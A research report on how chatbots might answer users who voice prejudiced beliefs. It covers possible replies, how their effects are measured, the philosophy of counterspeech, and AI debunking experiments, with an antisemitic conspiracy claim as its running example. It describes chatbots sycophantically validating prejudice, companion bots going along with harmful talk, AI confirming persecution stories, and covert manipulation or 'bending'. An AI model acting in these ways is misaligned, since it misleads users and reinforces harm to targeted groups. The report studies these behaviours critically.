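# Engaging or refusing when users voice prejudiced or hateful beliefs to chatbots

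## The possible replies and how their effects are measured

When a user tells a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini something hostile about Jews, Muslims, immigrants, women or gay people, the chatbot can decline to discuss it, call the view wrong, argue against it, ask the user to explain it, or agree. Experiments can partly answer which of these replies leaves the user less prejudiced and which harms the user or the group under attack, but the answer also depends partly on values.

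Prejudice is an unfavourable attitude towards people because of the group they belong to. A hateful belief is a claim about the world that feeds such an attitude, for instance that the group is criminal by nature or plots against everyone else. Hate speech is spoken or written language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, though definitions vary. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) treats hate speech as one part of a wider class of offensive content, and treats what counts as offensive as ultimately subjective.

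The attitude, the belief and the speech often occur separately. A person can dislike a group without having any theory about it, or set out a hateful theory in civil language. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) point out in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that word lists, a common tool for finding abuse, miss toxic content when the user phrases it politely.

### What the user is doing

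A user may state a prejudiced belief ("they control the banks"), ask for hateful content such as a racist joke or a leaflet, or abuse the bot itself. A few users show signs of planning violence.

These cases are worth separating because a refusal has a different effect in each. Refusing to write a leaflet withholds the leaflet, but when the user has only stated a belief, refusing withholds only the conversation. Insults aimed at the bot may target no one else. When there are signs of violence, someone may be in physical danger, and changing the user's mind becomes secondary. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to distinguish anger or political talk about violence from real planning, backed by human reviewers, bans and, in some cases, police involvement.

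The rest of this report focuses mainly on stated beliefs. Simply announcing a prejudice fits none of the three kinds of bad user behaviour that Zeng and colleagues identify: hostility towards the assistant, attempts to force it to break its rules, and requests for harmful content. A conversation can also shift from one kind of behaviour to another, as when a user states a belief in one message and asks for help writing it up in the next.

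### Six replies to one claim

The example used throughout is the false claim that "a secretive group with significant Jewish influence controls governments and media worldwide." It is one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories that Rabb, Levontin and colleagues presented to American adults in a January 2025 experiment, reported in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Suppose a user types the claim into a chatbot and gives as a reason that many of the people who run film studios and news companies are Jewish.

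| Reply | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I'm not able to discuss that. |
| Refusal with redirect | I'm not able to discuss that. I'd be glad to help with something else, though. Are you working on anything today? |
| Condemnation | That is an antisemitic conspiracy theory. It is wrong, and it does real harm to Jewish people. |
| Evidence-led engagement | Some media executives are Jewish, and many are not. Sharing a background is different from following a common plan, and these companies compete with each other and back rival politicians. The idea of a secret Jewish government owes a lot to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which *The Times* of London exposed in 1921 as a forgery, copied in large part from an old French satire. |
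| Question-led engagement | What would this group have to do for you to say that it controls a government? Can you think of a decision that shows it, and how could we find out who was behind it? |
| Validation | You're not wrong to notice that. A lot of people are starting to ask who is really in charge. |

Condemnation and evidence-led engagement both tell the user that the claim is wrong, but only evidence-led engagement explains why, starting from the user's own reasons for believing it. Question-led (or Socratic) engagement leaves the user to examine the claim. A small change of wording can produce a question that takes a conspiracy for granted, such as "Which families do you think are behind it?" Real replies often mix these approaches, for example with a sentence of condemnation followed by three paragraphs of evidence. An experiment that tests such a mixture against no reply at all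 can't show which part caused the effect.

Validation is easy to overlook because the words can be bland. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, give the example of "I think so", which is harmless on its own but harmful as a reply to the claim that all black people are violent. They found that existing safety filters did badly on such cases. Dinan and colleagues called this kind of validation the "yea-sayer" effect. It is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that in chats with companion bots, which play a friend or partner, users usually started the harmful talk and the bots went along with it in 45 to 70 per cent of cases.

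Many tests of chatbots check only whether a reply validates the user's prejudice. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias over several turns of conversation, counts agreement with a biased view as bias, even when the reply contains nothing derogatory, and exempts statements that call the view harmful or wrong. A flat refusal, a telling-off and a patient rebuttal would all pass, so such a test doesn't help in choosing between them.

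### What a reply could change

The most direct outcome is the user's confidence in the claim. Researchers ask for it before and after the conversation, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Rabb and colleagues had people explain the belief in their own words, had a language model condense each explanation into a statement, and asked each person how confident they were that it was true.

Favourability, a rating of how warmly a person regards a group, is the usual measure of the prejudice itself. It may not change when confidence in a belief does. A person can stop believing the story about the secret group and still dislike Jews. In the 2025 experiment, belief fell while favourability across the whole sample hardly changed.

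Both measures depend on what people tell a researcher, and some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. Behaviour is harder to fake. One behavioural measure is the re-offence rate, the share of conversations in which the user makes another offensive remark after the bot's reply. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a trial of chatbot conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online, measured how toxic their comments were and how they were moderated. However, a person who stops making offensive remarks may only have learned to keep quiet.

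A curt refusal can also bring the re-offence rate to zero by ending the conversation, which leaves the belief intact and may send the user to a more agreeable chatbot. Users leaving also distorts the other measurements. For example, if four users hold a belief with a confidence of 95 and six with a confidence of 70, the average is 80. If a scolding drives off the four firm believers, the average falls to 70 even though nobody has changed their mind.

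A reply can also affect bystanders. Most chats are private, but users publish some of them. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 conversations from links that users had made public. Someone who reads a long, courteous answer to the running example may conclude that the matter is open to reasonable dispute, which is what critics of engagement mean by legitimation. Researchers have to measure this effect by asking bystanders what they find acceptable and what they think others do, because the user's own ratings don't measure it.

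The hardest outcome to measure is the user's freedom to reach their own view. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, offers a workable definition, in which a person loses power over a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values. By that standard, true evidence against a false conspiracy theory helps the user. An AI that replaces the user's moral judgement with its own is harder to defend, and Sharma and colleagues see a risk in this even when it is meant to help. In the running example, a chatbot that invented its evidence might be very effective at lowering the user's confidence in their belief and still fail this test.

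User satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these outcomes. Sharma and colleagues found that users who rated their conversations approved more often than usual when the AI showed moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some of the worst cases in the wider sample, the AI confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. A validating reply to the running example would probably please the person who typed the message.

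### Reading the numbers

Suppose that 200 people believe the running example, with an average confidence of 80. A researcher tosses a coin for each of them. About 100 have an evidence-led conversation with a chatbot, and the others, the control group, chat with it about working from home. Afterwards, average confidence is 66 in the first group and 78 in the control group.

Confidence in the evidence group fell by 14 points, but it would probably have fallen by 2 anyway, because it fell by 2 in the control group, where nobody argued against the conspiracy. People who give an unusually high answer once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. The estimated effect is therefore 12 points. Assigning people by coin flip keeps the two groups alike, apart from chance. If people had picked their own conversation, those who agreed to argue about the conspiracy might have been the ones who already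 had doubts.

The question an experiment answers depends on what its control group receives. If the control group chats about an unrelated topic, such as working from home, the experiment shows whether arguing works better than leaving the subject alone. In a label-only condition, researchers tell people that their belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory but give no counter-evidence. Comparing arguing with this condition shows whether the evidence has any effect beyond that of the disapproval. Neither comparison shows whether arguing works better than refusing, which would require some participants to receive a refusal.

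Reports give the size of an effect in several ways, which are easy to mix up. A fall of 12 points from 80 is a fall of 15 per cent (12 ÷ 80 = 0.15). Rabb and colleagues give their main result both ways, as 13.1 points and as 16 per cent. The two figures differ more when a re-offence rate drops from 40 per cent to 30 per cent, which is a fall of 10 percentage points, or 25 per cent.

Researchers usually compare results from studies that use different scales by converting them to a standardised effect size, d. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the invented experiment is 24, then d = 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average person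 in the evidence group ends up less confident than about 69 per cent of the control group.

The size of d also depends on how much the scores vary. If they had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 12, the same 12-point change would have given a d of 1. Experiments that admit only believers can have a narrow spread of scores, which makes d larger even if nobody's views change any more. An average also doesn't show how many people changed. An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone shifted by 12, or that a fifth of the people shifted by 60 and the rest stayed where they were.

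Chance also affects the measured difference. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 24, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about 5 to 19 points. With ten people in each group, it would run from below zero to above 30. Researchers would call that result statistically non-significant, but the reply could still have an effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

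### How often users voice such views

The big studies of chatbot logs don't count stated prejudice as a class of its own, so the evidence on its frequency is indirect.

The closest figures come from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which classified 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9 per cent touched on politics, broadly defined to include immigration and government services. Most of the political messages asked for information, and 9.4 per cent gave an opinion or made an argument. Multiplying Zu's figures for the three collections gives roughly 19,400 conversations in which the user took an explicit political position, or about one in 220. Only some of those positions can be prejudiced, though some prejudiced remarks, such as a nasty comment about the neighbours, might not be counted as political. The rate also jumps with events. When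 the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of American political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points.

Automatic filters provide another measure, though an imprecise one. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of chats with a free, anonymous ChatGPT service, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05 per cent of user messages, but nearly nine in ten of those were sexual. The hate category accounted for 0.14 per cent of messages. In the publicly shared conversations that Yan and colleagues gathered up to October 2025, OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9 per cent of user messages for toxic content of any kind, ranging from 1.3 per cent on Perplexity to 4.0 per cent on Grok.

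Users whose messages are flagged for hate are seldom voicing a belief. Zeng and colleagues found harassment or hate flags on 1.10 per cent of user messages in their 2023 data. In a sample that their own word list had not picked up, most messages were requests for toxic material, such as racist stories and jokes. Of 76 matches they checked from their word list for identity-based hatred, only one was a user addressing such hostility to the assistant. They warn that these rates don't carry over to everyday use, because their data come from a site where people test and compare models.

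Abuse of the bot is much easier to find, though the figures for it have little to do with prejudice. A third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one, according to a report that Cawley (2026) covers in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. The report used 8 million messages that users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT volunteered between September 2025 and September 2026, according to *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. Zeng and colleagues put mistreatment of the assistant at only 0.90 per cent of messages. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of messages, and one abusive message is enough to include a user in the first.

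Stated prejudice is probably a very small share of the messages chatbots receive, but the total is enormous. Zu cites OpenAI's count of about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week by July 2025. If one in 100,000 voiced a hateful belief (a hypothetical rate), that would be 180,000 messages a week.

Such beliefs are not rare. In the survey by Rabb and colleagues, 50.3 per cent of the 2,432 adults who completed it and passed its attention check rated at least one of the six antisemitic theories as more likely true than false. This is not a national estimate, because the participants came from an online panel with roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Still, many more people seem to hold such beliefs than ever type them into a chatbot unprompted. The participants in that experiment described theirs because a researcher had asked.

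## Arguments about legitimising hate, silence and unrequested persuasion

A reply that lowers a user's confidence in a hateful claim may still be the wrong one to give. Some philosophers argue that debating hate makes it respectable, while others argue that letting it pass is complicity. A chatbot that tries to change a user's mind also faces the objection that the user didn't ask it to. Nearly all of this work concerns conversations between people, often in public, so the arguments need some adjustment to apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

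### Accommodation and blocking

The argument that engagement legitimises hate starts from a feature of conversation that the philosopher David Lewis called accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). Many remarks make sense only if the people talking take something else for granted. For example, "Even George Lakoff could win" sounds odd unless Lakoff is an outsider. If nobody has established that he is, listeners usually supply the assumption themselves and carry on as though everyone had agreed to it.

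Lewis compared conversation with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls. If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the count is still three. In conversation, the "score" tends to adjust so that whatever someone has just said becomes acceptable, unless somebody objects. Philosophers use the term "common ground" for the assumptions that the parties treat as agreed. People may accept an assumption for the sake of the conversation without believing it.

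In the running example, the user states the theory openly, so a chatbot can contradict it directly. The user's reason is harder to answer because it relies on an unstated assumption. Many people who run film studios are Jewish, but this supports the theory only if they act together as Jews. A reply that disputed only the number of Jewish executives would leave that assumption unchallenged, and the user could conclude that the plot was real but smaller.

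Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, show how this happens with a milder prejudice. A man sees a woman in a large car and says that she will no doubt have her husband park it. A friend who answers "I don't think so" contradicts him but could still add that she drives very well for a woman. The better response is what the philosopher Rae Langton named blocking, in which the listener makes the hidden assumption explicit and usually then denies it. A question may be enough. If the friend asks, "Are you assuming she can't park it because she's a woman?", the man has to defend the assumption or drop it.

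The evidence-led reply to the running example blocks the user's hidden assumption by pointing out that sharing a background is different from following a common plan. Asking what the group would have to do to count as controlling a government also keeps the theory out of the common ground, whereas asking "Which families do you think are behind it?" takes the theory for granted. Accommodation is therefore an objection to validation and careless engagement, but not to careful rebuttal.

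In *Beyond Speech Acts*, Mary Kate McGowan (2022) argues for a stronger premise, that every contribution to a conversation changes what is permissible next, even if the speaker has no authority and doesn't intend the change. In her example, she and a neighbour are discussing his dog when she mentions her own. From then on "the dog" means hers, and he would cause confusion by using it for his. By the same reasoning, two parties who argue about whether Jews control the world make it acceptable for them to argue about that, whichever side each takes.

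The harm this could do is clearest in public. *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?* (Lepoutre, 2019) draws on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that people must be able to count on others to respect them as equals if they are to take part in social life without fear. A public debate about whether some group are parasites removes that assurance even if the group's defenders win. Denying the slur may also make it more prominent, and McGowan has compared undoing its effects to trying to "unring a bell".

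Lepoutre's answer is what he calls positive counterspeech, which affirms a truth incompatible with the slur without repeating the slur. For example, a chatbot could explain how rival media companies compete and how governments reach decisions without using the phrase "secret Jewish government". The evidence that repetition does harm is mixed. Lepoutre cites a study in which people who read a health leaflet listing vaccine myths beside the facts were more likely than non-readers to mistake the myths for facts. But in *Counterspeech*, Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) point to more recent experiments suggesting that people often exaggerate the risk of backfire, though those experiments tested only the fact-checking of misinformation.

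According to Lepoutre, corrections of the rumour that American health reform would bring in "death panels" failed mainly when people had first repeated the rumour. This result is awkward for chatbots, because a user who types out a conspiracy theory has just repeated it.

Other philosophers doubt that these mechanisms support such strong conclusions. Heck argues in *Pornography and Accommodation* that Langton and Caroline West used an oversimplified model of accommodation to explain how pornography spreads contempt for women. In *Regulating speech*, Wodak (2024) disputes McGowan's further claim that the way speech changes norms provides a justification for regulating it. Lewis himself described accommodation as a tendency that holds within limits.

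### Platforms as evidence

Neil Levy's *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019) gives a different reason for thinking that rebuttal can fail to repair the damage. Levy distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a claim is true, from higher-order evidence, which bears on how people came to believe it and how far to trust their judgement. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out half of the same restaurant bill and get £34 and £36, both should become less sure of their answer, although neither has found a mistake.

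Levy argues that an invitation to speak at a university is also higher-order evidence, because it marks the speaker as competent and worth hearing. If the speaker then denies climate change, a devastating response from the audience can show that the denial is wrong, but not that the university was wrong to treat the speaker as an expert. Levy notes that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just so they could say they had taken part. In *Solving the Authority Problem*, Cousens (2023) similarly argues that hate speakers can gain standing from a public debate even when they lose it, and can then do more harm with what they say next.

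Levy argues that a platform gives speakers credibility by selecting them. A university chooses its speakers from many possible speakers, whereas a man on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner has chosen himself and gains no credibility from standing there. Levy applies the same distinction to a documentary which claimed that root-canal treatment causes cancer. Netflix selects its films, so appearing there gave the documentary a little credibility that it would not have gained from YouTube, where users post their own videos.

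The legitimation argument against a careful rebuttal is weak in an ordinary private chat. Someone who types a theory into a chatbot is in the position of the man on the soapbox. The chatbot answers whoever writes to it, so a reply does not imply that the writer deserved one. There is no audience, and usually no member of the group under attack is present to lose the assurance that Waldron describes. The user raised the subject, so it is already on their mind.

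The argument that discussing hateful claims legitimises them is stronger if the chatbot is selective. Users who know that it refuses to discuss some hateful claims can take its willingness to discuss another as a sign that this one is more respectable. For example, a user who saw it refuse to discuss a theory about Jews and then patiently rebut one about Muslims might conclude that the second theory is more credible.

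A user can also take a refusal as evidence for their belief. One reader objected to Levy that speakers use a ban to present themselves as dissident truth-tellers. Levy accepted that the risk was real and said that whether a debate or a ban confers more legitimacy is partly an empirical question whose answer may differ by issue. In this respect, the running example looks like a bad case for refusal, because someone who thinks that a hidden group controls the media already has an explanation for why a large company's chatbot won't talk about it.

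Private chats do not become a platform just because a chatbot has millions of users. Lepoutre worries that a government spreads a slur further by denying it, since everyone hears the government. A chatbot's rebuttal reaches only people who raised the subject. But a single chatbot repeats its habits on a scale that no human debater could. If it tends to dispute the number of Jewish executives without addressing the assumption behind the number, it will make that mistake in many conversations. Its manner may also teach users how people normally treat the subject. McGowan's theory allows for this, because she holds that remarks change the norms of the wider social practices they belong to.

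When a user publishes a conversation, it has an audience again, and the user decides what that audience sees. The evidence-led reply in the running example opens with "Some media executives are Jewish, and many are not." A screenshot cropped after the first five words would be useful to an antisemite. Researchers could test the whole argument by showing bystanders the same claim followed by a refusal, a condemnation or a rebuttal, both in full and cropped, and comparing how respectable they find the claim.

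### Silence and the duty to object

If assumptions become common ground when nobody objects, silence helps to establish them. Cousens discusses an example from the philosopher Ishani Maitra, in which a white man abuses an Arab woman on a crowded subway train while the other passengers look on. Maitra thinks their silence gives him authority he didn't have when he boarded. Cousens doubts that bystanders are so important. He imagines the man saying the same words to the woman when they are alone before a school board meeting, and argues that the man's authority comes from his place in a racist society. If Cousens is right, a chatbot's silence doesn't give the user any new authority.

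In *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, Jeffrey Howard argues for a duty to object that does not rely on complicity. He argues that everyone has a duty to rescue others from serious danger when the burden on the rescuer is reasonable. Suppose Samantha is urging Lenny to kill Victoria, and Bart can intervene only by talking Lenny out of it. If this would place little burden on Bart, he must try. He must also try to dissuade Samantha if she is alone with him and tells him that she is thinking of attacking Victoria herself. The duty applies even before anyone has a plan, just as a duty to save swimmers includes putting up signs about dangerous currents.

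The version with only Samantha and Bart is closest to a chatbot conversation, because the person who needs persuading is the speaker. But Howard limits his argument to speech that openly or implicitly encourages criminal violence, and the user in the running example has not called for anything. Extending the duty to that user requires two more claims, both empirical, that the belief makes violence or some other serious harm more likely and that a conversation could reduce the risk.

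Even if a chatbot can't have duties, the company that decides how it replies can. Cepollaro and colleagues consider whether the duty of counterspeech falls on institutions or on those with unusual influence over what people hear, among others, and a large AI company plausibly belongs in both groups. McGowan's objections to "more speech" as the remedy for hate speech include that it puts the burden on the victims, that answering back may be dangerous, and that people rarely do it in practice. These objections don't apply to software, because a user can't frighten it or wear it out.

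The duty of counterspeech that Howard describes is meant to protect potential victims, so it requires counterspeech that works. Counterspeech that is likely to inflame the speaker is wrong, even when it is honest and well meant. He suggests that people concentrate on audiences who find them credible, as when a deeply conservative Muslim critic of the West argues against terrorism. It isn't obvious who would find a chatbot credible on the subject of Jewish power. If arguing made users who voice such beliefs worse and refusing did not, Howard's principle would favour refusal.

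A chatbot might also object to hateful views to reassure the people they target. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, Lepoutre argues that counterspeech is better than bans at blocking the damage that public hate speech does to its targets' dignity. In a private chat there is usually nobody to reassure, so this reason matters little unless someone shares the conversation.

Whether a refusal counts as an objection depends on the purpose of objecting. Cepollaro and colleagues define counterspeech by its aim of counteracting harm, and they allow that changing the subject can qualify. Cousens mentions pointedly ignoring a hateful remark as a way of denying it recognition. Saying "I'm not able to discuss that" keeps the user's theory out of the common ground by stopping the conversation from building on it. It also differs from the subway passengers' silence because the user can see that something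 about the message triggered it.

Yet the sentence doesn't indicate that the theory is false. A user could just as easily conclude that the theory is true and the company has forbidden its chatbot to admit it. Following the refusal with "Are you working on anything today?" softens the rejection and makes the objection even harder to notice. Adding a reason, such as "because it's a false and antisemitic claim", makes the objection unmistakable, but it also adds condemnation.

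A bare refusal can therefore meet the demand not to go along with hate, but it meets Howard's demand only if it makes someone safer. In *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, Langton (2026) distinguishes between two things counterspeech might do: contradict harmful speech and undermine the power that makes it harmful. A bare refusal doesn't contradict anything, but an experiment could measure whether it weakens the user's belief.

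### Persuading someone who did not ask

The user in the running example made a statement and did not ask the chatbot to assess it. One objection to trying to change the user's mind is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people for their own good without their agreement. On this view, adults are entitled to make up their own minds, and a company that uses a conversation to improve its customers' opinions treats them like pupils.

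A user who voices a prejudiced belief has raised the subject, which partly answers the objection that disagreeing is unrequested persuasion. McGowan includes among the general norms of conversation that people should have enough evidence for what they say, and a speaker who lacks it is open to criticism. Someone who tells another person that Jews run the world can hardly complain when the other person disagrees. But this wouldn't justify a chatbot in bringing the subject up again a week later, or in continuing to argue after the user had asked to drop it.

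Persuasion meant to protect Jews is also hard to call paternalistic, because paternalism concerns the good of the person being persuaded. Howard adds that being talked out of a bad idea may be stressful but does no harm, because it doesn't set back the person's interests.

Silencing people is often criticised as paternalistic. *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (Levy, 2019) describes the debate over whether universities should exclude speakers, in which supporters of exclusion sometimes appeal to paternalism about what people should hear, while opponents appeal to intellectual autonomy. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the running example for the user's own good is also being paternalistic, and it withholds information that might have helped the user.

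Manipulation is a more serious charge, because a person can benefit from being manipulated and still have a grievance. A chatbot can give users reasons that they can inspect, check and reject, or it can steer them by bypassing their judgement, for instance by flattering them, leaving out inconvenient evidence, or finding out what they fear and exploiting it. An emotional appeal can also give users a reason, as when a true account of how a conspiracy theory harmed one family is both moving and a good reason to think again. A useful test is whether the method would still work if the user knew what the chatbot was doing and why.

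Howard's account shows how easily a concern for results can blur this line. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people reach moral judgements by intuition and find the arguments afterwards. He concludes that effective counterspeech may need to supply new experiences and feelings through stories, films or meetings. He even counts reminding speakers that their words are illegal as legitimate counterspeech if it works. That may be reasonable when someone's life is at risk, but it would permit far too much as a general rule for a chatbot that talks to people about their opinions.

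Cepollaro and colleagues describe a case in which ten people have come to believe that dieting has no health benefits. A compelling attack on the credibility of the person who misled them would persuade nine to drop the belief, but without really understanding why it is false. Presenting the data would persuade only five, but they would have some grasp of the evidence. In an experiment that measured only confidence in the belief, the attack would appear more effective. Preferring the data depends on judging that understanding is worth having, and measuring confidence cannot establish that.

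A gentle reply can have a hidden aim. Caponetto and Cepollaro describe "bending", in which the listener pretends to have heard something more innocent. In one example, a man says that a woman will have her husband park the car, and his friend replies that this is a good idea because the husband needs the practice. The man can save face by going along with this, and the sexist assumption drops out of the conversation. A chatbot could bend the running example by replying, "You're right, a handful of owners have far too much power over the news." The user might then happily discuss media monopolies and forget the claim about Jews.

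This reply is tactful among friends but would be a poor habit for a chatbot. It relies on pretence, and the user may well hear it as agreement, in which case it would validate the belief. It may also work less well than it does in company. Caponetto and Cepollaro attribute its success to the social consequences of saying something openly sexist in front of others, which a user alone with a chatbot doesn't face.

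Question-led engagement can also hide its aim. A chatbot is steering the user if it presents its questions as curiosity when they are meant to lead to a particular conclusion. It can avoid hiding this by saying, "I think this is false, and I'd like to ask you some questions that might show why." Experiments can measure how well covert persuasion works and how much of the effect is lost when the chatbot declares its aim, but they can't show that a larger effect would justify the concealment.

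### Who decides what is prejudice

All of these arguments assume that someone has correctly identified the view as prejudiced. That is easy in the running example. It is harder with a user who writes, "We should let in far fewer immigrants," than with one who writes that immigrants from a certain country are inferior to the people already here.

Lepoutre's distinction between falsehoods about policy and falsehoods that deny a group's basic equality helps to separate the two users. The second has denied other people's equal standing, while the first has stated a policy preference. That preference may rest on beliefs about housing and wages, on a view about how much a country owes to outsiders, or on contempt for foreigners, and the chatbot can't tell which from the sentence alone. If the user adds "because most of them are criminals", the chatbot can correct the factual claim, but the correction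 wouldn't show that the country should admit more people.

Levy's argument against giving people a platform applies only when there is good reason to think a view is wrong, so it has little bearing on the first user. When a reader asked him about people who insist that evidence for racial hierarchy is being suppressed, he replied that a question doesn't become open again just because someone challenges the answer. That reply is sound when the answer is right, but people with the wrong answer can use it too.

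*Not up for debate*, an article about speakers at universities, calls an issue epistemically settled if empirical evidence and cogent arguments support only one side. The article finds reasons against excluding speakers even on some settled issues, and reasons for excluding them on some unsettled ones. Whether an issue is settled therefore doesn't by itself determine whether to discuss it.

If a chatbot wrongly takes the first user for a bigot and refuses to talk, the user has no way to show that it was mistaken, whereas if it responds with evidence, the user can at least answer back. That favours engagement in doubtful cases. But trying to change the user's mind is also most objectionable in those cases, because one company would be pressing its own answer to a political question on a very large number of people. With the first user, the chatbot can correct errors of fact and set out the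 main considerations without trying to change the user's mind about immigration levels. AI companies have written rules on objectivity for such topics.

Researchers could ask people from across the political spectrum to sort statements like these. Agreement would probably be wide on the claim of inferiority and much lower on remarks that mix policy with generalisations about a group. A company could use the results to see which of its decisions users are likely to dispute, but not to determine which side is right, since a prejudice can be so widespread that hardly anyone in the sample recognises it as one.

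## Experiments in which AI argues against prejudiced beliefs

Few people would dispute that the running example is false and prejudiced. Whether a chatbot should answer it with evidence depends largely on whether evidence can persuade people who believe it. Many psychologists expected that it couldn't, because they thought that conspiracy theories meet a need, such as for certainty or control, and that people who want to believe something will find reasons to dismiss the facts.

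### The original experiment

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested a simpler explanation, that earlier attempts at debunking had been too general. Two people can believe that NASA faked the moon landings for different reasons, and a leaflet that addresses one person's reasons will miss the other's. A large language model has information about nearly every well-known conspiracy theory, so it can respond to the reasons each believer gives.

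Each participant first described a conspiracy theory that they believed and the evidence they saw for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a debunking group or a control group. In the debunking group, they gave the model the participant's rating, along with the participant's written reasons as the first message of the conversation. They told it to persuade the participant, in simple language, that the theory was unsupported. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group had a similar conversation about an unrelated subject. Everyone then rated the original statement again. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

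The researchers ran the experiment twice, with a total of 2,190 American believers. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (d = 1.15), and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more (d = 0.79). These are large effects for one short conversation, though most people did not switch from belief to disbelief. In the first study, 27.4 per cent of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that the results were four to five times larger than the team had expected, which led them to recheck all their data.

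The change also lasted. When the researchers followed up after ten days and two months, belief had not risen significantly from its level just after the conversation. About 14 per cent of people did not complete the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The effect was smaller for people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than the control group's, but the confidence interval was 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be close to zero. Belief fell more among people who trusted AI and public institutions.

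Participants had chosen their own theories, on subjects such as election fraud and the Covid-19 pandemic. People can believe many of these theories without hating anyone, so the study did not show whether the method would work on prejudice.

### Which part of the conversation matters

The conversations might have worked because of the facts in them, because people defer to a machine that seems impartial, or because the chatbot was patient and polite. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

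| Version of the conversation | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Told the model to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Short | Told the model to keep its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
| Debate | Presented the conversation to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Declared aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
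| No facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. Declaring its aim, for example, seems to have reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The researchers estimated at least a 97 per cent chance that the chatbot kept at least half its effect. A chatbot can therefore be open about its aim and still change people's minds, which removes one excuse for covert persuasion.

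The version without facts is the closest of these to condemnation, though its replies were gentler than "It is wrong, and it does real harm to Jewish people". The model said that the theory was false, as instructed, and then used analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of its first messages, it asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events in question, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Some of the 3.8-point fall in belief would probably have happened anyway, because belief in the control group of a second experiment fell by 1.4 points. The instruction also excluded sources and careful reasoning, so the result doesn't show that facts alone make the difference.

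The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, compared a full conversation with a single tailored message. The conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and the message by 11.8. After adjusting for the control group, the message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect. That is encouraging for ordinary chatbots, because a user may read only one reply. But the participants had already written out their reasons. A chatbot that receives only "they control the banks" has much less to respond to, and might do better to ask for reasons first.

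Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate what the chatbot did in each conversation. Belief fell further when the chatbot used more evidence and cited more sources, but building rapport made no detectable difference. This seems at odds with deep canvassing, whose practitioners rely on non-judgmental listening.

Chatbots can reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people don't think they are talking to an impartial machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) went further and concluded that such chatbots work despite people's awareness that they are AI. The second study is a useful check on the method because Costello,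 Pennycook and Rand contributed to most of the other studies of it.

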